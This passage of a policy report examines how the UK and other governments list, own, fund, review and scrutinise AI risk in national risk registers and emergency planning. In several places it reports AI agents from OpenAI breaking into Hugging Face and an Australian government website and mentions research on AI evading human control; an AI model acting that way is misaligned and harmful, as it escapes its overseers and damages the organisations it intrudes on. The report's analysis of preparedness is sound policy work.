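The People's Action Party has governed Singapore since 1959, so its ministers can start a twenty-year project and expect colleagues to finish it. In Britain or the United States, the next government may cancel a long-term AI plan that its predecessor funded. If Singapore uses foresight well, political continuity may explain much of the success, and other countries cannot gain that continuity by opening a foresight centre.

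Some published scenarios show a divided or weak government, which suggests that this continuity does not stop officials from imagining the government failing, though it could make them reluctant to. In "People Interrupted", which a serving official wrote for the Civil Service College's journal, the civil service and political leaders are divided, displaced professionals organise, and the opposition gains members. In 2012, after an election that many considered a turning point, the Institute of Policy Studies ran a public project on how the country might govern itself. Participants chose the credibility of the government as one of three main forces, and one of their scenarios had a weak central authority. Still, officials can tolerate an unflattering story more easily than a recommendation that would reduce their power, and the published work contains few such recommendations.

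Singapore's size is another reason for caution about copying its approach. The head of the city-state's civil service can bring the relevant people together quickly, whereas an idea in London or Washington has to pass through far larger departments and often other levels of government. Larger countries could still use many of Singapore's tools. A deck of cards or a two-week newsletter costs little, and a large country could put one official in charge of both foresight and planning. Small states also have less influence over AI developers, so Singapore's scenarios understandably focus more on coping with other people's technology than on controlling it.

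A government that acts decisively on its view of the future can also do more damage when that view is wrong. Peter Ho, the former head of the civil service, gives an example in an essay in the 2019 issue. In the 1960s Singapore's leaders feared that the population would grow from 1.8 million to an unmanageable five million by 2000. In 1972 they began a campaign called "Stop at Two". Within three years the birth rate fell from 23.1 to 17.7 per thousand people, below the target of 18. The officials had not allowed for the education, jobs for women and rising incomes that would later reduce births anyway. Ho advises running pilots and being willing to reverse a policy that is going wrong. For AI, that would mean testing a defence system in one hospital before installing it in all of them.

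The most serious doubt is that little of the evidence comes from outsiders. The Centre's staff wrote the handbook and the anniversary issue, and its parent office describes the structure. Foreign visitors and international organisations have mostly repeated those descriptions. Thirty years of practice, steady demand for training and the spread of futures teams to other agencies suggest that officials find the work worthwhile. But people can find a workshop stimulating without deciding anything differently, and Singapore has not published evidence that would show whether the work changes decisions.

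## What listing AI changed in plans, ownership and budgets

British ministers' responses to a listed risk are easier to trace than Singaporean ministers' use of a scenario, because the British system is meant to work in steps that leave records. A department takes ownership of the risk, writes a plan, builds what the plan needs, rehearses it and finds the money. According to Westminster Brief's *National Resilience Planning* (2026), Dame Angela Eagle, a Cabinet Office minister, told MPs in June 2026 that the classified assessment "embeds clear accountability for lead Government Departments across all risks", but AI is a difficult case for that claim.

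### Who owns the risk

Some risks have an obvious owner. In December 2025 Keir Starmer (2025), then prime minister, told Parliament that responsibility for severe space weather, which can disrupt power grids and satellites, would move from the energy department to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT would have to coordinate across government so that the country could limit the harm.

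Responsibility for AI was more scattered, because DSIT's Central AI Risk Function kept the government's AI risk register but the department did not own every risk on it. Feryal Clark (2024), then a DSIT minister, said the register dated from 2023 and helped officials track and reduce the risks. Her predecessor, Saqib Bhatti (2024), had said that the team also worked out who in government owned each risk, while DSIT took charge of measures that cut across departments. In 2024 the government promised to start publishing the register that spring, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that reproduces parliamentary answers. No public version appears to exist, so outsiders cannot see who is listed as owning each risk.

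In January 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, was asked whether the government had defined a level of dangerous capability in AI models that would trigger action. He replied that DSIT leaves such thresholds to whichever department owns the risk in question. The Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence were responsible for that work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The AI Security Institute, then part of DSIT, would test models and pass on what it learned. Narayan did not say whether any of the four departments had set a threshold.

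This makes some sense, since the Home Office knows more about chemical weapons than a science ministry does. But a single AI model could help with both a pathogen and a cyber attack, and it is unclear which minister would decide what to do if the institute found one. Loss of control is even harder to assign, because no department's existing policy area covered it.

The arrangements changed in July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished DSIT. The table combines the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), ministers' answers and Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*, which reports that AI regulation went to the business department.

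| Job | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | DSIT | Cabinet Office, with a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government |
| AI Security Institute | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| AI regulation | DSIT | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
| Disinformation and online safety | Mainly DSIT | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) |
| Danger thresholds for weapons of mass destruction | Four other departments | No change announced |
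| AI risk register, including its loss-of-control scenarios | DSIT's Central AI Risk Function | No new owner named |

The last row matters most. When asked about adding loss of control to the national register, Jarvis pointed to DSIT's register. Five months later DSIT no longer existed, and the fact sheet does not mention its register or the team that kept it.

The Cabinet Office is the most likely new owner of the register, since it took over AI strategy and the institute. The business department is also possible, because the risk team began as part of the work on regulation. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* describes the government recruiting the team for a central function meant to keep regulation consistent. Narayan holds posts in both departments, so he may be responsible for the register either way. In September 2026, the Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management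 Toolkit* still asked departments to share their AI risks with the team at DSIT, a ministry that no longer existed.

Reorganisation could also drive away the scarce specialists the AI Security Institute depends on. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. But the institute is now in the same department as the COBR Directorate, which runs the national resilience system and manages crises. If the institute's researchers and the emergency planners start working together, the move could do more to prepare the country than the chronic-risk entry has.

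### Whether there is a plan

In February 2026 DSIT received a parliamentary question about how preparedness for AI loss of control was coordinated across government. Narayan replied on 5 March that the AI Security Institute was studying abilities that could help AI evade human control, and how prone models are to act against their developers' intentions. He also cited the Alignment Project, a consortium distributing up to £27 million for research on making AI systems follow human goals. He added that the government would legislate where the evidence showed serious gaps.

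The question was how departments would prepare for an emergency, and Narayan named no committee, plan or lead department. The research could help to prevent an emergency, but nothing in his answer was a mechanism for coordinating departments. A confidential plan may exist, but he could probably have said so without revealing its contents, so his answer is modest evidence that there wasn't one.

The Cabinet Office published a progress report on national resilience alongside the new register in July 2026. Its one paragraph on AI covers jobs, social trust, deepfakes and cyber attacks, and ends with a promise to "continue to explore the challenges these evolving risks could present". In the same report, officials promise an energy resilience strategy and a transport resilience strategy in 2026, and describe a pandemic strategy they had already published. Each strategy has a stated subject and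 date, so critics can ask for any that fails to appear.

By the autumn, ministers had become more specific. Professional Security's *Minister on AI, comment* (2026) quotes Narayan as saying on 12 October that the government would "now develop robust ways for government to respond to agentic AI incidents", including how to contain them and support the people affected. The word "now" suggests that officials had not yet finished this work. Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents* reports that the government also accepted that such incidents could move faster and spread further than the emergencies its existing arrangements were designed for. This admission is important because generic plans for power cuts and computer failures had been the main substitute for an AI plan.

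Responsibility is still divided. DCMS will work on the response with the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Jarvis, the security minister, leads a wider programme against cyber attacks. He, Narayan and the cyber minister, Baroness Lloyd, jointly lead the use of AI to find weaknesses in government systems. Three ministers can share that programme, but officials would need to know which minister was in charge if agents were inside a hospital network.

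The legal changes are also unsettled. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the government will amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Lords, to help protect organisations from loss of control and to deal with serious incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, read the announcement as a promise only to consider such changes. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, published by ITPro, quotes her as saying that it contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also warned that a reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services. If so, an incident in Britain similar to the Hugging Face one could fall outside the law, because AI developers and websites that host models would not clearly count as essential services.

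### Capabilities and exercises

In an internal exercise called the National Capabilities Assessment, officials check whether the government's plans would work by comparing 23 response capabilities with the demands of the reasonable worst-case scenarios. In 2026 a dedicated team, supported by the Government Office for Science, challenged the results for the first time. The Cabinet Office says it is now dealing with weaknesses found in several areas, but it does not list them.

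The UK lists AI as a chronic risk, and chronic risks have no reasonable worst-case scenario, so officials have nothing to measure their capabilities against. Unless the classified assessment contains a scenario that the public one lacks, they cannot check whether anyone could trace and stop a group of AI agents in the way they can check whether the country could cope with a flood that drives people from their homes.

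A similar check on local resilience forums began with a pilot in September 2024. It has covered subjects including evacuation, fuel, transport, power, water, telecoms, floods, animal disease, terrorism, cyber incidents and excess deaths, but not AI. Good plans for several of these subjects, especially cyber incidents and telecoms, would still help in an AI emergency.

The government has made more progress in using AI to protect its own computers. Two pilot schemes found and fixed more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine reports that officials repaired more than 400 software flaws found at internal events using frontier AI, and that a central monitoring service helped cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Such measured results are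 rare in this field. The repairs make a break-in less likely, but they don't show what departments would do after one, and Narayan himself called a breach of government defences by AI "likely, if not inevitable".

Governments use exercises to rehearse their response to a risk, and the UK has held a very large one for pandemics. Exercise PEGASUS had three main days and involved government departments, the devolved governments and local resilience forums, with contributions from businesses, charities and academics. Its early findings went into the pandemic strategy of March 2026 within months of the exercise, as the process intends. A full report is due in the winter.

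There appears to be no public record of a British exercise about an AI emergency. The next large opportunity to rehearse one is ALBISTON SHADOW, the home defence exercise in 2027. According to Defence Online, it will run for several days and test preparedness for hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as cyber attacks, sabotage and disinformation. The Cabinet Office expects local responders, ministers and hundreds of officials to take part. Neither source's description of the exercise mentions AI.

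The organisers could easily include AI-made disinformation or a faster cyber attack, since a hostile state would probably use both. But everyone in an exercise about hostile states will look for one behind each attack. Officials would learn more about unauthorised agents if one of the attacks turned out to come from a company's failed test. They would then have to find the company, persuade it to stop the agents, and tell the armed forces that there was nobody to retaliate against.

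### Where the money went

AI safety has received public money. The table lists the main public funding lines, with the two biological ones at the end. Adding up the amounts could count some money twice, because some of the smaller lines may come out of the larger ones.

| Date or period | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100m | Start-up funding for the Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Security Institute |
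| 2025/26 | £66m | AI Security Institute |
| 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60m a year, £240m in total | AI Security Institute |
| October 2026 | £120m extra | AI Security Institute |
| Described in March 2026 | Up to £27m | Alignment Project, research on controlling AI |
| Undated | £5m | Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000 for AI security research |
| October 2026 | £40m | National Agentic Security Unit |
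| October 2026 | £165m | National AI Biosecurity Initiative |
| October 2026 | £154m | Stronger cyber defences |
| 2026 strategy | About £1bn | Health protection, including preparation for pandemics |
| 2026 progress report | £1.83bn | Network of National Biosecurity Centres |

DSIT (2025) set out the institute's planned budgets in October 2025. Annual funding falls from £66 million to £60 million, a cut of 9% before inflation, and then stays the same for four years. DSIT describes this as money "to maintain current operations". Steady funding helps an institute keep its staff, but a flat budget is hard to reconcile with the government's view that AI might advance very quickly.

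A year later, the government increased the institute's funding by half. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports an extra £120 million for the institute in the October 2026 Budget. If ministers spread the extra money over the same four years, its average funding would rise to £90 million a year.

The same Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. For emergency planners, this is probably the most important line in the table because it is the only one specifically for responding after agents have escaped, a task with no owner in the public register. The unit's value will depend on whether it has staff on duty at night, contacts at the developers and the authority to instruct other departments.

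Most of the AI biosecurity money, £100 million, will go to a new laboratory, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The other £65 million is for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for their models. The credits are not public money, and the laboratory will partly depend on companies whose models the government also tests. Eastern Eye also reports £60 million for an AI-based Cyber Shield and £70 million for a centre that looks for vulnerabilities. Both probably fall within the £154 million for cyber defences.

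The table leaves out some spending that is only loosely about AI. The government announced £90 million over three years in *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK government* (2026), but this is for general cyber resilience, although Jarvis cited it when asked about AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure. The Budget also included £140 million for investing in British AI companies, which is industrial policy.

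The two biological sums total about £2.8 billion, nearly eight times the institute's £360 million. The ratio is not very informative, because health protection has to reach a whole population and new centres are expensive to build, whereas the institute mainly employs researchers and runs tests on computers. The sums may also cover different numbers of years. Part of the biological money also prepares for AI, however it is labelled in the accounts, because the response to a biological attack that used AI would draw on hospitals and vaccines.

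The purposes of government spending on diseases and on loss of control of AI are more informative than the amounts. The government funds research on diseases, surveillance to detect them and services to treat people. Until the Budget of October 2026, the funding it had published for loss of control was mainly for research and testing.

### Whether the register led to the money

The UK government announced funding for its AI taskforce before it listed AI in the public risk register. Ministers first mentioned the taskforce in March 2023, in an update to the UK's foreign and security policy. On 24 April, the government issued a press release announcing an initial £100 million for the taskforce to help the UK build and adopt the next generation of safe AI. Officials added AI to the public register as a chronic risk in August, and cited the taskforce there as existing government action.

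Safety was part of the case for the taskforce, so the same worries may lie behind both it and the register. But in April ministers spoke mostly about economic growth, better public services and British control over an important technology. They planned to spend the money on AI infrastructure and on buying AI for public services. By the time they announced Hogarth as chair in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023), they were describing safety research as one of the taskforce's central tasks, and the budget was still £100 million. That change also came before the August register.

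Ministers gave other reasons for later funding too. The institute's £240 million came from the 2025 Spending Review, as part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That plan is mainly about using AI to grow the economy. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government argues that Britain will benefit economically from AI only if its infrastructure, services and businesses can withstand AI-enabled threats.

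The Government Cyber Action Plan of early 2026 is backed by more than £210 million. In a statement published by UK Parliament, the government says the unit running the plan is acting on recommendations from the National Audit Office and the Public Accounts Committee. Auditors had identified a failing and asked for a response, whereas a risk register entry does not require one, particularly if it lists AI among long-term challenges.

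Officials may still have used the classified assessment to argue for money in private. Departments do not normally publish their bids to the Treasury, so a search of public documents could miss this. But the timing is evidence against a large effect. The public register listed AI as a chronic risk in 2023, 2025 and 2026, while the institute's planned funding fell slightly and then rose by half. The unchanged listing cannot by itself explain both changes.

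Incidents explain the rise better. In September, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, it emerged that an OpenAI model had also broken into an Australian government health statistics website, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. On 22 October, two days before the Treasury's announcement, organisations around the world took websites offline after AI models found serious flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The PHP flaws were found too late to have shaped much of the Budget, but the two break-ins came early enough, and it would be strange to fund a unit for rogue agents without them.

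Other countries have funded AI safety institutes without first listing AI in a national risk register. The United States announced its institute in November 2023, 16 months before President Trump ordered officials to draw up a register. Singapore also has an institute, but no public register that lists AI. Ireland and New Zealand both list AI among their national risks, but neither appears to have founded a comparable institute. These are only four countries, and money could also explain which of them have institutes. The United States is home to most of the leading AI companies and can afford to test their models, whereas Ireland might reasonably rely on work done elsewhere.

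Even an acute entry with a high score does not guarantee preparation. Pandemic flu had a scenario, a lead department and a place near the top of the British assessment for years before 2020, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the country was badly prepared for a pandemic. The £1 billion pandemic strategy and the largest exercise came after Covid-19 had killed many people. Pandemic flu's long history in the register did not lead to that funding earlier, though it may have helped officials act faster once they had the money.

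The register may have a smaller effect through risks that already have owners. For example, AI could help someone design a pathogen, and the UK already had a biological security strategy with 15 outcomes and staff to deliver them. When ministers wanted to spend £165 million on AI and biology, they could build on existing surveillance and countermeasures programmes. The government had no equivalent for AI agents acting without authorisation, so it had to propose a new unit. No published document shows that the register caused this difference, but we would expect it if risks with an owner and a plan are easier to fund.

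### Whether the register was ever meant to move budgets

A defender of the register could object that budgets are the wrong test, because the UK Government aims the public version at people who work on risk and resilience, including those in businesses and charities. A hospital that reads it and prints backup paper forms has benefited, even if the Treasury never uses it. On this view, evaluators should look for effects in local plans and the decisions of company boards.

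Plenty of evidence shows that the register reaches local planners. Three days after the 2026 edition came out, Gwent Prepared, the resilience forum for Gwent in south-east Wales, announced it on its website in *UK 2026 National Risk Register Published* (2026). The forum described the register as a way to raise awareness and help organisations prepare together. The announcement shows the register reaching planners as intended, but it came so soon after publication that it could hardly show a changed plan.

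The government could easily collect better evidence. It already reviews the forums' work through its local capabilities assessment, and it could ask each forum what it changed after reading about AI. A useful answer might be that a council had identified which of its emergency systems rely on an AI model, or that an ambulance service had practised working for a night without one. No findings of this kind appear to be public. Companies are even harder to judge, because a firm that improves its cyber defences in 2026 may be responding to an attack on a competitor, a government pledge or its insurer.

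The objection is a fair defence of registers in general, but it works less well for AI. A planner in Gwent can look up flooding and learn that the power may fail for days, which is enough to decide where to put a generator. The same planner looking up AI will find no scenario to rehearse and no lead department to call.

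## Keeping an AI entry up to date and checking it from outside

Even if a planner did find a scenario for an AI emergency, it might describe systems that developers had since replaced. The UK published its last two registers 18 months apart, on 16 January 2025 and 14 July 2026. The length of task that models can complete about half the time gives a rough idea of how much can change in that period. METR estimated that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, the limit for the best models would grow from one hour to about six hours between the two registers. In May and June 2026, the AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated a doubling time of about four months, although the institute counted only tasks that models complete 80% of the time. At that rate, one hour would grow to about 23 hours, or nearly three working days.

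An AI that can complete longer tasks can't necessarily do proportionally more harm. The best models also now score above 16 hours, a range where METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks give unreliable results. Officials may therefore have no reliable way to measure how far AI has advanced since the July register.

The information can also get older than the interval between editions suggests. The UK Government says the assessment behind the 2023 register was final in autumn 2022. The next edition came out in January 2025, when that assessment was about 27 months old. Over that period, task length grows about 14-fold on the slower estimate and more than 100-fold on the faster one.

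The Chronic Risks Analysis, which contains the UK's main public entry on AI, could go up to four years without being replaced. In its foreword, Pat McFadden calls it "a snapshot in time" and promises a new one before the end of this Parliament, which can last until the summer of 2029. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow about 4,000-fold over four years, a figure so large that it mainly shows how little anyone can say about AI that far ahead.

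### What the UK means by a dynamic assessment

The UK government describes its classified assessment as "a dynamic assessment process", in which officials reassess risks more often than they used to. They revise risks on a rolling basis in update cycles, one of which began in June 2025. By mid-2025, the government had set up five expert groups to challenge the results and planned three more. The fields it named include human welfare, security, economics and behavioural science, but not AI.

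If the impact score of a risk rises substantially, officials mark the risk as a priority for a national exercise. In 2026 the UK Government raised the impact score for losing the drinking water supply to 5, the highest score, after further analysis of the effects on essential services, so this risk should now be a priority for an exercise.

As a chronic risk, AI has no score of its own, so it could get into that queue only by raising the score of a listed risk, such as a cyber attack.

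The dynamic process also depends on the Chronic Risks Analysis, which the UK Government does not necessarily aim to update regularly. Departments are meant to work from it when they consider how AI affects their own risks. In 2028 a department could reassess the risk of cyber attacks on hospitals, follow the rules, and still rely on an account of AI from 2025. The simplest remedy would be to update the four pages on AI without waiting for the other 25 risks.

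Outsiders cannot easily tell when officials last reviewed a particular risk. The government promises to update the public register only "at appropriate intervals". In November 2024 the MP Phil Brickell asked when the next edition would appear and whether Parliament could contribute to it and scrutinise it. The reply, reproduced in StreetGuide's *National Security* (2024), began with the statement that all risks were "kept under review to ensure that they are the most appropriate scenarios". Jarvis used the same words 15 months later, when an MP asked about loss of control. Ministers could give that answer about any risk in any year. Adding the date of the last review to each entry would be more useful and take almost no effort.

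The assessment's method changes more slowly than its scores. A review of how it should treat several scenarios for one risk is still under way. The Cabinet Office expects to apply the lessons from 2027, at least two and a half years after the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended using more than one scenario.

### When to look again

A government can review an AI entry on fixed dates, whenever the evidence changes, or after events that it has named beforehand.

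Fixed dates make delays easy to notice. Irish newspapers noticed the missing 2025 assessment because the government had published one almost every year. But it is hard to choose an interval that suits every risk. A three-year cycle may be fine for floods, but a cycle short enough for AI would waste a lot of work on risks that hardly change. The 2022 assessment used about 280 pieces of data for each of the 89 published risks. Officials could collect that much for AI every six months, but not for the whole list.

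Rolling updates focus work on the risks whose evidence has changed, so they suit a long list of very different risks. But without a deadline, nobody can say an update is late. Departments and expert groups also have to stay available all the time, and readers have to compare scores from different years. Local planners have to notice each change and decide whether to revise their own registers.

Reviewing after a named event takes little work until the event happens. The Hugging Face break-in would have been an obvious trigger, since it came to light just after the 2026 register. The government does not appear to have revised the register since. This approach is weak because somebody has to think of the right events in advance and then hear about them. A company could delay the review by keeping an incident quiet. Gradual change, such as more hospitals coming to depend on the same model, might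 never trigger a review.

For AI, it would make sense to set a maximum time between reviews and name events that would prompt an earlier one. With a review every six months, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow only about threefold between reviews, even on the faster estimate. The events could include agents breaking into an outside organisation, or the standard tests no longer being able to measure the best models, which has already happened. Officials would not have to rewrite the whole entry each time, because AI capabilities change within months, while the list of hospitals that use a particular supplier probably changes over years.

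### Who checks the entry from outside

Outside checks matter partly because ministers' attention shifts. In February 2026, Narayan, the AI minister, told an inquiry by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that international discussion had moved from "super long-term risk" to harms people experience now, which he called "a very helpful shift" (transcript in *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He had good reasons to welcome it, including child safety and violence against women. But five months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and by October he was promising a plan for such incidents.

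The UK Covid-19 Inquiry wanted an independent statutory body to examine the country's preparedness for the largest emergencies. The UK Government refused, arguing that it could get independent advice without one. It instead promised panels with chairs from outside government. The panels would read plans, interview officials and recommend improvements. The government would publish their conclusions and its response, subject to security classification.

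These panels could be valuable, but they have started slowly. They were due to begin work in April 2026. In July the Cabinet Office reported only a pilot, held the previous December, and said the full programme was still to come. The panels will review the "whole-system" risks in the classified assessment one at a time, so they will never review AI unless that assessment includes an unpublished acute AI risk.

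Finding independent members for an AI panel could also be hard, because the people who know most about advanced AI often work for its developers or hope to. In its letter of 4 September 2026, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee objected that Matt Clifford, who chairs the public research funder ARIA and used to advise the prime minister on AI, had a clear conflict of interest because he had taken a role with Anthropic. A panel would need to publish its members' interests and include some people from fields such as hospital management.

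The letter's main subject was the Hugging Face incident. The committee asked about reporting rules, voluntary commitments, what the incident meant for the UK's approach to AI safety, and how confident ministers were in developers' tests before release. None of its questions concerned the risk register. It asked for a reply by 18 September and said it intended to publish both letters. But a committee has limited power to make a government act. Its predecessor asked in 2023 for an analysis of gaps in AI regulation, and the current chair, Chi Onwurah, was still raising the matter in February 2026.

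The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) records its nineteenth session, on 9 July, when three former insiders spoke. Ed de Minckwitz, once chief of staff to the deputy prime minister, said that departments must not "mark their own homework" and that the Cabinet Office should regularly test their assumptions. He also said that attackers took nine months to exploit a software flaw in 2022 and now take nine hours, while the government had postponed its 2030 target for making its own organisations resilient to cyber attacks. He told the committee that he now works for a company that sells risk and AI governance systems, so he has an interest in the subject, but anyone can check whether the target has moved.

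Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, described a more demanding check, in which testers keep increasing the strain on a British bank to find the point at which it fails. A similar test for AI, perhaps run as a simulation, would take a model away from a hospital for longer and longer until staff could no longer treat patients safely. That would show more than a review of documents. De Minckwitz pointed out that the cyber security bill then before Parliament required organisations to have plans but not to test them.

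Individual MPs can find gaps too. In a debate on 2 June 2026, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Preparedness for National Emergencies* (2026), Alex Sobel said that the government had no power to shut down a data centre in an AI emergency. He had proposed an amendment to create that power, covering both AI-driven cyber attacks and superintelligent AI running in British data centres. Whether or not a shutdown would work, his point is more specific than anything in the public AI entry. In the same debate, Graeme Downie recalled officials accepting that a threat from Chinese-made communication modules was feasible and would do significant harm, but suggesting that there might be no need to prepare for it because it was still theoretical, a reason they could also use to dismiss loss of control over AI.

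### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Governments have good reasons to keep parts of an AI entry secret. A detailed scenario could show attackers which supplier serves the most hospitals and how long those hospitals could cope without it. Developers may share less about their models if they expect officials to publish the information. AI agents that can search the internet could also read a published plan for containing them.

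These reasons apply to some details more than others. A House of Lords committee on extreme risks called for more openness in 2021. In the 2023 register, the UK Government said it had left information out only for specific reasons, such as national security or commercial confidentiality. McGuinness thought only "quite a small portion" of the useful information had to stay restricted. He was also sceptical of companies that want more secret intelligence before they prepare, because such intelligence rarely removes the risk and they have to keep their services running whatever the threat. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, called the government's habit of keeping information to itself "a serious failing".

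The best recent comparison is an assessment of how ecosystem collapse, which like AI is a long-term risk with uncertain effects, could threaten national security. In a debate on Parallel Parliament (2026), the MP Adrian Ramsay said the government had released a redacted version in January 2026, and only after a freedom of information request from the environmental group Green Alliance. By June, MPs were using it to argue for better preparation. The Cabinet Office reports that since publication the government has commissioned a three-year research programme on indicators and early warning. Officials might have commissioned the research anyway, but publication allowed people outside government to press for it and does not seem to have done obvious damage.

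Secrecy can also hide neglect. Defence Online reports that officials are now revising the "War Books", the government's classified crisis plans, which they last updated in 2004. Few people outside government could have known how old the plans were.

Publishing a document does not guarantee that it is kept up to date, however. The general guidance on the role of local resilience forums is public, and according to a speaker in the June debate it dates from 2013. Downie described what happened when Storm Éowyn cut off power in his part of Scotland in January 2025. In the village of High Valleyfield, a plan almost ten years old said that the community centre would open. The council had forgotten the plan and did not know who had the keys. But the plan was public, so residents knew about it and sorted things out for themselves.

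For AI, a government could publish who owns the risk, when officials last reviewed it, an outline of each scenario and the events that would prompt another review. It could keep specific weaknesses and emergency contacts secret, and let a small group of MPs with security clearance read the unpublished parts. If the outline were too sensitive, it could publish only the title, as the UK did with end-to-end encryption in the Chronic Risks Analysis. Publishing a title for loss of control would at least confirm that somebody was working on it.

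Exercises need similar treatment. De Minckwitz wanted the government to publish the findings of each one and its plans for fixing any problems. The government has promised to do so for the largest exercises unless there is a good reason not to, but warns that publication may take up to 12 months. For AI, a short list of urgent corrections within a few weeks would be more useful than a full report a year later, when the models would have changed.

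### Questions for any country's AI entry

An outsider can put these questions to any government without first deciding how dangerous AI is.

| Question | The failure behind it |
|---|---|
| When did officials last assess AI, and by what date must they do it again? | Ireland published no strategic assessment in 2025, and its government said that the 2024 edition was still valid. |
| Who owns the risk, and who takes over if that body closes? | Britain abolished the department that kept its AI risk register and named no new owner for it. |
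| Could someone plan from the description? | New Zealand's examples cover only the misuse of AI, so they don't help a hospital whose own AI system fails. |
| Is there more than one serious scenario? | In 2019 British officials allowed for 820,000 deaths from pandemic flu but only 200 from any other new disease. |
| Which events would bring the next review forward? | OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in a week after the UK's 2026 register, and no published rule required officials to reopen the register. |
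| Has anyone outside the responsible body tested the plan? | Nobody had tested the plan for High Valleyfield, and the council could not find the keys. |
| If the government has withheld something, does it say so? | The public saw part of the British assessment of ecosystem collapse only after a freedom of information request. |
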